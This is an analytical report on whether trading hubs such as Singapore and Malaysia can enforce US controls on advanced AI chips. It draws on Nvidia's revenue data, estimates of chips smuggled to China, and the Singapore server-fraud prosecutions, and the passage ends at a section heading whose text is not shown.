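# Trading hub states and the enforcement of AI chip controls

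## How AI chips pass through a trading hub, and whose law applies

Companies train and run large AI models on advanced AI chips, often using tens of thousands at a time. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's designs. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the modernisation of the Chinese military. Many chips reach their users through a trading hub. A trading hub, or entrepôt, is a state whose economy depends on goods that firms buy, store, invoice or send on there for use elsewhere. Singapore is the standard example. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates also matter, partly because both host large data centres. US officials suspect that restricted chips reach China through such hubs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control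 agency, lists Singapore and Malaysia among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Whether hub states can enforce the controls on this flow depends partly on what their officials can see of a chip's journey and partly on whose law they have to apply.

### The route of one server

In a hypothetical chain of sales, Nvidia sells eight chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds them into a server with memory, cooling and network links. The server maker sells the server to a distributor in the United States, which sells it to a cloud company with its registered office in Singapore. The cloud company has leased space in a Malaysian data centre, so it has the server flown there. It then rents out the server's computing power over the internet to a customer in another country.

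| Stage | Owner of the server | Where the latest bill goes | Where the server is | Who computes on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly | Server maker | Taiwan | Taiwan | No one |
| Sale to distributor | Distributor | United States | Taiwan | No one |
| Sale to cloud company | Cloud company | Singapore | In the air to Malaysia | No one |
| Installation | Cloud company | Singapore | Malaysia | Cloud company |
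| Rental | Cloud company | The customer's country | Malaysia | The customer |

Title (legal ownership) and the invoice separate from the cargo as soon as the distributor buys a server that is still in Taiwan. The next sale moves them to Singapore, though the server may never go there. This is ordinary business. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) relays Nvidia's explanation that many US and European customers use their Singapore entities to buy products bound for Western countries. Singapore could therefore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue while receiving very few of its shipments. Nvidia's more recent accounts sort revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, but the *Segment Information* note in its filing for the year to January 2026 cautions that the end customer and the shipping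 location may be elsewhere, so these figures don't show where the chips are either.

In the last row of the table, the server sits in Malaysia, and customers abroad use its computing power over a network. This is called remote access, and it doesn't move any chip across a border. Customs officers can count servers at the port, but they can't tell who will log in six months later.

If the plane stops in Singapore and the server stays in the hold, the server is in transit: it passes through one country on the way to another without entering its market. If handlers unload it in Singapore and put it on a truck to Malaysia, the transfer is called transshipment. If the cloud company brings the server into Singapore, keeps it for a month and then sends it to Malaysia, this is a re-export, the sending of goods from the country that first received them to another. The end user is the person or firm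 that finally uses the goods, which may not be the buyer, the firm on the invoice or the carrier. Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a user, use or place other than the one declared or officially authorised, as when the papers name the Malaysian data centre but the server turns up in Shenzhen.

Diversion can happen without a border crossing. If the cloud company quietly sells the server to a Chinese-owned firm in the same building, the end user has changed even though the server hasn't left the site. Rental is harder to classify, because the cloud company can truthfully say that it still owns the server and that the server is at the location given in the paperwork, even though a customer the paperwork doesn't name gets all the use of it. Whether US law already covered such rentals before the November 2026 rule is disputed. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote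 Access and Advanced* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the US government's account of the earlier legal position as contestable.

### Why US law follows the chip abroad

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, so US export law applies to the item and the technology behind it, not just to what crosses the US border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* (2026), which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations, covers every item of US origin "wherever located". It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US parts or software make up more than a set share of their value, which is 25% for most goods and destinations.

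A chip made in a Taiwanese factory might escape both tests, but the foreign direct product rule closes that gap. The version for advanced computing has two conditions. First, the chip or computer must be of a type on the US control list, and it must be either the direct product of specified US technology or software, or made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of such technology. Leading chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so in practice nearly every advanced AI chip meets this condition. The second condition concerns the destination, which can now be "any location worldwide". Morrison Foerster notes that the AI Diffusion Rule introduced this scope and that the Bureau kept it when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026.

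Under the same regulations, an export that passes through other countries counts as an export to its destination. The rules also cover shipments between two foreign countries and a change of end user inside one country, which would include the sale to the firm in the next hall. Even when an item is subject to US law, not every sale needs a licence. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, whether a particular transaction needs one depends on the type of chip, the destination, the use and the user.

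So a trader in Singapore who has never visited the United States can break American law by selling a Taiwanese-made server to a Malaysian firm. Catching the trader is harder. US law authorises the Bureau's officials to investigate abroad and to make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the user the exporter named. But under the regulations, those officials must act with due care in a foreign jurisdiction and, as far as possible, consistently with the host government's laws. Complying with either US rules or local law does not excuse anyone from the other. The hub's government controls the company registry, the customs records and the power to search a warehouse.

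### Why the hub has no duty to enforce it

On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that the country's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows the major multilateral export control regimes, including measures of the UN Security Council (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). The US chip rules are unilateral, meaning that one state set them alone, and Tan said Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce them.

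Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave the reasoning in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Any of some 200 countries could issue export measures, he argued, and Singapore could not be bound to enforce them all, so it would enforce the ones that states had agreed on. This is a serious argument for a country whose trade is three times its GDP. A hub that enforced the US list would soon have to explain to China why it did not enforce the Chinese one, and Balakrishnan wanted to be able "to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington".

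Singapore's own law still prohibits some of the conduct that worries the United States. The Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* lists the possible offences: exporting, transshipping or transiting strategic goods without a permit; brokering them without a permit or registration; and giving false or misleading documents or information. The last matters most for chips, because a trader evading a US control usually has to lie to someone about the end user, and that lie may be a crime in Singapore even if the onward sale is not.

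Singapore also has a self-interest in foreign export rules, because its government and companies use high-end Nvidia chips. Balakrishnan said the country therefore has to watch the rules of the states that supply them. He promised that Singapore would help with investigations, or at least look harder at the data, when a trading partner raised a concern. It is less clear how far Singapore would go without a request. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about a March 2026 US indictment over the diversion of AI technology to China. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, replied that the United States had not approached Singapore with information about any Singaporean involvement, and that Singapore would only investigate breaches of its own laws (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

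### The US controls on China, 2022 to May 2026

The first controls, issued in October 2022, restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. A second round a year later, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued partly to make the first more effective, extended the chip controls to more countries and added a headquarters test, so that they covered firms with a Chinese parent wherever those firms were located. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it was never enforced. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the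 earlier limits. Epoch AI, a research institute, thinks this increased the incentive to smuggle. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, loosened policy by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The ceiling is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, with a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth. TPP is the US measure of computing power, based on a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms still needed a licence, as they had since November 2023.

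A hub can tell little from the cargo about whether a shipment is lawful under US rules, because two identical shipments to the same Malaysian data centre can differ in legality. Until November 2026 the United States enforced no general licence requirement on chips going to Singapore or Malaysia. Whether a sale there was lawful depended largely on who owned the buyer and who would use the chips. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) warns exporters that a deal can need a licence because of the customer's ultimate parent, even when the customer is in a third country.

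The January 2026 rule also made the route matter. An H200 shipped directly from the United States to a Chinese buyer gets a case-by-case review, while the same chip re-exported from Singapore to the same buyer still faces a presumption of denial. The routes are treated differently because the new policy relies on tests in American laboratories before shipment and on a count of the chips that leave the country. A hub enforcing this rule could therefore be stopping a chip that the United States might have approved if it had been shipped directly. In addition, for a year and a half the published regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that the responsible agency had said it would not enforce, so a customs officer in a hub who wanted to apply US law exactly would have had trouble determining what it required.

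### Enforcing, looking away, or lacking the means

US rules make exporters and resellers responsible for tracing end users. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, notes that exporters already have this duty down the supply chain but finds gaps in enforcement. It recommends stronger and more consistent verification by intermediaries, many of which do business in hubs. Much also depends on the hub's government. It may enforce, using whatever its own statutes allow. It may look away, because the trade is profitable or because it doesn't want to take sides. Or it may lack legal power over the goods, inspectors who can tell one server from another, or records of who rents what. In either of the last two cases, controlled chips can get through, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Shanmugam's answer of April 2026 is consistent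 with a government that would act if someone sent it evidence, and also with one content not to ask. The difference matters because training and shared intelligence help a government that lacks the means to enforce, but do little when a government chooses to look away.

A restraint agreement, under which states limit the development of advanced AI or the computing power used for it, would face the same problem. To check that each party had kept within its limit, someone would need to know where the chips were and who was using them. On the route above, the invoice is in Singapore, the machine is in Malaysia and the user is in a third country, so no single government has the whole record.

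The legal position would be different, however, under a limit that states had agreed to share. The US controls are unilateral, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gives their purpose as restricting China's ability to obtain technology for its military. Their terms also change with American policy. The January 2026 rule, for example, caps shipments of a chip to China at half of what US customers have received, which protects American buyers and has nothing to do with any hub. With a shared limit, the parties would have accepted the restriction themselves, and a hub could enforce it without siding with one customer against another. Singapore's ministers have said that agreed regimes are the kind Singapore enforces. They were speaking of existing regimes, mostly on weapons and dual-use goods, but it is reasonable to infer that they would treat a limit on computing power the same way.

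An agreed cap on total computing power would also require more of a hub than the United States does now. To apply the US controls to a cluster of chips in Malaysia, an inspector mainly has to find out whether a firm from China or a few other listed countries owns or uses it. Under a cap, the hub would have to count every large cluster in the country, including those no government objects to, and keep the count correct as owners and tenants changed.

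## Singapore's share of Nvidia's billing and estimates of diverted chips

Customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of Nvidia's $130.5 billion revenue in the year to 26 January 2025 (fiscal 2025), according to the company's annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2025). Only the United States had a larger share. Two years earlier, Singapore's share was 8%, or $2.3 billion. The Singapore government's press statement of February 2025 gives a share of 22%, which comes from Nvidia's accounts for a single quarter, August to October 2024.

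### What the billing figure measures

Until late 2025, Nvidia assigned each sale to the country where the customer received the bill. In a footnote to its fiscal 2025 figures, the company said that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing while our products are almost always shipped elsewhere" and that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of total revenue.

The Singaporean minister Tan See Leng told Parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that most were for major enterprises and the Singapore government. This is lower than Nvidia's figure for the year, but the two are compatible because Tan's covers only the August to October quarter.

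| Fiscal 2025 | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billed to Singapore | 18% | $23.7 billion |
| Shipped to Singapore | Under 2% | Under $2.6 billion |
| Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere | Over 16% | At least $21.1 billion |

If the minister's 1% held for the whole year, the remainder would be at least $22.4 billion. Both remainders are minimums because the subtraction assumes that everything shipped to Singapore was also billed there. If a US cloud company paid from California for chips it installed in Singapore, for example, even more of the Singapore billing would be for goods that went elsewhere.

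The $21 billion remainder can include lawful sales as well as smuggled chips. If an American company buys chips through its Singapore subsidiary for a data centre in Ohio, the whole purchase is included. So is a lawful sale to a Chinese customer, and in fiscal 2025 Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence. Some of the money may not have been for AI chips, since Nvidia's total revenue that year included $11.4 billion from gaming products.

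But the remainder doesn't rule out smuggling, either. Nvidia's direct customers are mostly server makers, distributors and similar firms that resell to others, and its shipping figures cover only its own deliveries, not those later sales.

The Singapore line can also omit chips that are diverted through Singapore. Suppose a server maker with a US billing address buys chips, builds them into servers and sells the servers to a trader in Singapore, who sends them on to China. Nvidia's accounts would show a US sale and no shipment to Singapore. The physical route in this example resembles the one behind the fraud charges that Singapore brought against three men in early 2025. According to the government, servers that may have contained Nvidia chips went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and their final destination was unknown (Fortune, 2025).

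### The congressional letter and Singapore's reply

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said matched leading US products at a fraction of the cost. On 29 January John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, rejecting some people's view that R1 showed the US chip controls had failed (House Select Committee on China, 2025). They asked for tighter controls, including on the H20 chip and on shipments through third countries with a high risk of diversion, and cited Singapore's 22% share of Nvidia's billing as an example. "Countries like Singapore", they wrote, should face strict licensing requirements unless they were willing to crack down on Chinese transshipment through their territory.

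The two lawmakers treated the gap between billing and delivery as a warning sign, without claiming that 22% of Nvidia's chips were being diverted. The gap is a fair reason to ask where the chips went, but a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore would be a poor remedy if it applied only to the destination and not also to the buyer. Chips must enter Singapore to be transshipped through it, and Nvidia had disclosed in the filing the letter cites that shipments there were insignificant. The requirement would cover only those few shipments.

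Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry replied within three days in a press statement. It cited Nvidia's view that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore, and added that the government expected US companies to comply with US export controls. By the time Tan spoke in Parliament, as Heijmans (2025) reported for Bloomberg, Washington was looking into whether DeepSeek had been getting chips through Singapore.

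In the same parliamentary sitting, Jamus Lim, an opposition member, accepted that booking revenue in Singapore was legitimate accounting but argued that the imbalance invited action from abroad. Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, replied that there was "nothing unusual or unbalanced" about it for a country with so many regional headquarters, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

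Tan told members that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore "did not involve physical shipments into Singapore". That is a good answer to the charge that Singapore's customs officers let the chips through, at least for Nvidia's own deliveries, but he didn't say where the chips had gone. His government could find out part of this by asking the companies that were billed, but the checks he described covered only what had arrived in Singapore.

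### Nvidia's change to customers' headquarters

Singapore's share of Nvidia's billing stayed high for as long as public figures were available. Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region (Q1 2015–Q1 2025)* (2025) shows $9.0 billion billed there in the quarter to April 2025, or 20.5% of revenue. Two quarters later, Nvidia switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters because it believed this gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue" (*Segment Information*). It also restated earlier years, so the two methods can be compared for fiscal 2025.

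| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $ billion | By billing address | By headquarters | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | +16.2 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | +3.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | +7.9 |
| Singapore and all other countries | 31.6 | 4.4 | −27.2 |

Nvidia's restated figures no longer list Singapore separately. Customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China account for only $4.4 billion, so at least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore must have come from American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies. This supports the claim that Singapore was mainly an invoicing address. The $16.2 billion rise in the US figure also fits Nvidia's explanation that many of the customers were Western.

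The rise in the China row complicates that explanation, because at least $7.9 billion of sales to companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong had been billed elsewhere. Nvidia doesn't say where, but Singapore was by far the largest billing address outside the United States and Taiwan, so some of these sales were probably billed there. They are not evidence of smuggling, since Nvidia reported them openly and many may have been H20s, which the US did not restrict until April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's imports of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and that restriction at almost $18 billion. Still, Singapore's press statement of February 2025, which mentioned only US and European companies, was probably incomplete.

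The new method is more useful in one respect, because it bears on the headquarters test in the US rules. But outsiders can no longer see whether billing through Singapore rises or falls, for instance after a prosecution or a new US rule. Revenue from a cloud company based in Singapore now falls under "Other", which covers most of the world and totalled $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026. If the company buys its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, the revenue may appear under Taiwan instead. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe, but gives no location for the other 24%.

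### Estimates of chips diverted to China

Company accounts can't show how many chips were diverted, so researchers have used court cases, news investigations and evidence from the black market in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown, calculates a total and repeats this many times to produce a range. The researchers modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company in a third country, order large volumes from server makers or chip companies and send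 some of the chips on to China.

The researchers guessed at inputs such as the number of cloud companies acting as fronts, and tied these guesses to reported cases where they could. As a check, they also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

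Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later projected the CNAS figure through 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate so far. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, to account for newer and faster chips, and it converts the other two estimates to the same unit. The ranges below are 90% intervals.

| H100-equivalents smuggled | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
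| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total to end of 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI combined two estimates. To estimate diversion from the legal supply chain, it added up publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, reduced the total for allegations that may be false or overstated, and scaled it up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. To estimate resale inside China, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, which gave a median of about 700,000.

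One weakness of the diversion estimate is that two cases account for nearly 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged cases. The larger is the US indictment of employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors state outright that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but Epoch assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, partly because other passages of the indictment suggest that most of the servers went there. The second case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that appears to have imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia later catalogued at its sites. Epoch assumes that anywhere from none to all of these went to China.

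The detection rate matters even more and could account for most of the width of Epoch's range. Epoch's median assumption is that about 25% of diversion has been discovered, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. It based the figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, since there is no measured rate for chips. If the known cases put 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

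The three estimates are close to each other, but they don't confirm one another as strongly as independent estimates would. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on CNAS's, and Epoch's resale calculation takes its 2024 dealer numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are off in the same direction.

It is also unclear how much the smuggled chips matter to China. Epoch's median estimate is that they provide roughly a third of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a larger total, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, because it includes computing power that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Epoch's median would be a little under a quarter of that total.

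Customs records provide evidence independent of journalists and dealers. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. The higher Chinese figure is consistent with this explanation because selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while exporters have good reason to mislabel them in Malaysia.

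The discrepancy may also have innocent causes. Import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics record where they were sent, so a Malaysian-built server that travels through Hong Kong can create a gap between the two. Not every server contains AI chips, but if all of the missing $3.2 billion were AI servers, it would equal roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch's larger cases. A single country would then account for a substantial part of Epoch's total.

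Researchers have documented far smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It believes this almost certainly understates the true volume, because it could count only chips that the records named explicitly. The customs gap is about 240 times as large, so the higher estimates rest mostly on inference. I think there is strong evidence of large-scale smuggling but only weak evidence for any particular total.

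Even if every smuggled chip had been billed to Singapore, which is very unlikely, smuggled chips would probably have made up less than half of the goods billed there that went elsewhere. Several cases in Epoch's database imply a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, Epoch's median estimate for 2024 is worth about $4 billion, and the top of its range about $10 billion. In Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which covers nearly the same period, at least $21 billion of goods billed to Singapore went elsewhere.

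### Records that would settle the question

Nvidia could partly show where the chips billed to Singapore went by publishing the country of first delivery for those orders. It must have the delivery addresses, since it can report that less than 2% of its revenue came from shipments to Singapore. The data would show how much went to the United States and how much to Malaysia. However, many of the addresses would be server factories, and the data would not show where the chips went from there.

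To follow the chips further, an investigator would need serial numbers. They would have to match Nvidia's sales records with the server makers' records of which chips went into which server and who bought it, then with customs records in the destination country, and finally with the machines in the data centre. A chip that appears in all the records but not in the data centre is missing. If it turns up in China, investigators can use its serial number to identify the last declared owner. Customs declarations generally describe goods by type, value and weight, so matching the customs records would require either new rules or access to the traders' invoices and packing lists.

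CNAS proposed two ways to collect such data. The Bureau of Industry and Security could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Smugglers would lie or stay silent, but the Bureau could trace a chip found in China to whoever last reported having it. Chip designers could add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and the Bureau could make regular proof a condition of export licences. Either system, if made permanent, would be close to a chip registry.

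Checking a random sample of chips would be quicker than counting them all. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, launched in October 2026, that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI computing power. It puts 72% of the total since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs data could show inspectors where to look, but not whether a particular chip is still there. Epoch's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's stock has been smuggled. If inspectors drew 2,000 serial numbers at random from chips sold outside China and 3% were missing, they would fail to find about 60, which would place the true share at roughly 2% to 4%. They would need a larger sample than this, because whole racks of chips tend to go missing together, and they would have to allow for broken and scrapped machines. They would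 also need permission to enter private data centres in many countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

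## The Singapore server-fraud prosecutions

Singapore has brought one large criminal case over AI servers, and it began with an anonymous tip. Home affairs minister K Shanmugam told reporters on 3 March 2025 that the tip had not come from any foreign government and that the United States had made no request. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), law enforcement agencies carried out raids on 26 February and arrested three men. Prosecutors charged them with fraud the next day.

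The American server makers Supermicro and Dell had supplied the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, to companies in Singapore. The servers had already gone on to Malaysia. Singapore's government had asked the United States and Malaysia for information because, Shanmugam said, "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

Prosecutors have since charged two more people and six companies. No court has ruled on the charges, so the police account of what the defendants did is still an allegation.

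### The defendants and the charges

| Defendant | Role | Charges by November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive of the Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer of the Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales of the Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and A-Speed Infotech | The three companies in the Aperia Group | 5, 2 and 1 of fraud |
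| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Company that ordered servers from Supermicro | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Companies that bought servers from Aperia | 6 and 35 of money laundering |

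Wei, Woon and Li were the three men arrested in February 2025. Prosecutors first accused Wei and Woon of defrauding Dell, and on 6 March they added a charge concerning Supermicro. Chua (2025) reported in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* that Wei and Woon had allegedly assured Supermicro that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient or end users. Li, a Chinese national, faced a separate charge of lying to Supermicro in 2023 and a new one over access to a bank account. Investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and were asking foreign police forces for help. The prosecutor opposed releasing Li, saying he might collude with others because he had close ties to a nominee shareholder of a company in the case, meaning someone who holds shares on another person's behalf.

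On 13 March 2025 prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*. At about $25,000 per H100, the price implied by several of Epoch AI's cases, that sum would buy 15,600 chips, or about 2% of Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled to China by the end of 2025. This comparison assumes that all the money was spent on chips and that all the chips went to China. Singapore's authorities have not said how many of the servers, if any, ended up there.

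Prosecutors charged no one else for almost 13 months. On 2 April 2026 they charged Lim with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) says that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three falsely told Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers. The police were investigating 22 people and companies in all.

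Prosecutors expanded the case in July 2026. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), the Aperia officers had also made false end-user statements to Supermicro and to Asus, a Taiwanese computer maker. Prosecutors charged companies for the first time: the three Aperia firms and Luxuriate Your Life. They also revised the case against Li, whom they had accused in 2025 of saying that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. In July, they alleged that he told Supermicro that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was its employee. The police say both statements were false.

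The July charges also covered about S$38 million in criminal proceeds that Wei allegedly put towards a house, which the police value at about S$55 million. The police have barred its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The house and the seized money are together worth about US$43 million, or 11% of the value of the transactions cited in court.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged Shi, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the sales from May 2024 to February 2025, and Boult's *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked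 Case* (2026) puts their value at more than US$100 million. At Epoch's price, 917 servers with eight H100s each would cost over US$180 million. If the true total is close to US$100 million, many of the servers held fewer or cheaper chips, so multiplying 917 by eight is not a reliable way to estimate the number of AI chips.

Wei pleaded not guilty, according to Hess (2026) in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*. His lawyers told the press that he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case*. The court set pre-trial conferences for Wei and the companies for 14 August 2026. The next court date for Shi, Superphi and NJ Global Financial is 4 January 2027, according to EconoTimes.

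Li's name has also come up in the investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in Epoch's database. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says he took part in major decisions at the company.

### What prosecutors must prove

The main charge is fraud under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison. As the text in Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B* shows, a person commits the offence by making a false representation "fraudulently or dishonestly". It also covers abuse of a position of trust and failure to disclose something that the law requires a person to disclose. To convict one of the Aperia officers, prosecutors have to show that:

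- someone told a supplier, outright or by implication, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers;
- the statement was untrue or misleading, and the person making it knew that it was or might be;
- that person acted fraudulently or dishonestly; and
- the officer conspired in this.

The definitions in Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424A* are broad. A representation can be about someone's state of mind, which helps the prosecution because an end-user statement is mostly a promise about the future, and a buyer who already plans to resell is misstating a present intention. A form submitted to an automated ordering system also counts as a representation, even if nobody at the supplier reads it.

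The mental element is narrower. IRB Law's *Cheating under Penal Code 1871* explains that a person acts dishonestly if they intend a wrongful gain or loss, or if they do something they know honest people would consider dishonest. A person acts fraudulently if they intend to deceive someone and gain an advantage by it. A clerk who copied last year's end-user form without thinking would have acted neither dishonestly nor fraudulently.

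The parties may dispute the meaning of "end user". A cloud company that owns servers and rents them out could honestly believe that it is the end user, even if a supplier would apply the term to the customer who logs in. The new wording of the charges against Li avoids this problem, because prosecutors only have to show that his company never meant to hold and lease the servers. Aperia would struggle to use the argument for any servers it sold outright. Proof of the 41 sales to Superphi and NJ Global Financial would be good evidence that Aperia was not the end user of those 917 servers. Prosecutors would still need orders, emails or earlier resale contracts to show that Aperia planned to sell the servers when it made its statements to the suppliers.

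### What they don't have to prove

The prosecution doesn't have to show that any server reached China, or even Malaysia, that anyone breached US export law, or which chips the servers contained. These are the facts that a government with "no visibility beyond our borders" would find hardest to establish. If Aperia told Dell it would keep the servers while planning to sell them to another firm in Singapore, the offence was complete before any of them moved.

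Prosecutors also don't have to prove that the lie deceived anyone, as they would for the older offence of cheating, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023). The false statement doesn't have to be material either, so prosecutors can succeed without showing that Dell would have refused the order if it had known the truth. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Penal Code offence* describes the change as a focus on the offender's culpability instead of the effect on the victim.

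Singapore didn't write this law with export controls in mind. The ministry's example is the manipulation of LIBOR, an interest rate used to price financial products around the world, where prosecutors struggled to identify who had relied on the banks' false figures. Parliament passed the provision in 2019, but the government held back the part on contracts for goods and services until online shoppers had easier ways to recover small losses. That part took effect on 28 July 2023, four months before the first false statements alleged in the server case. If the same statements had been made a year earlier, prosecutors would have had to rely on an offence such as cheating and show that the statements had deceived someone at Dell or Supermicro, because the fraud offence then in force, section 424A, excluded statements directly connected with a contract for goods.

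In March 2025 Shanmugam also raised the possibility of a different fraud, in which customs documents misled Singapore's own agencies about the servers' final destination. The fraud charges that police have announced since then concern statements to suppliers. A case based on customs documents would have needed evidence of where the servers were really going, and much of that evidence would be in Malaysia or beyond.

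### Conduct that the fraud law can't reach

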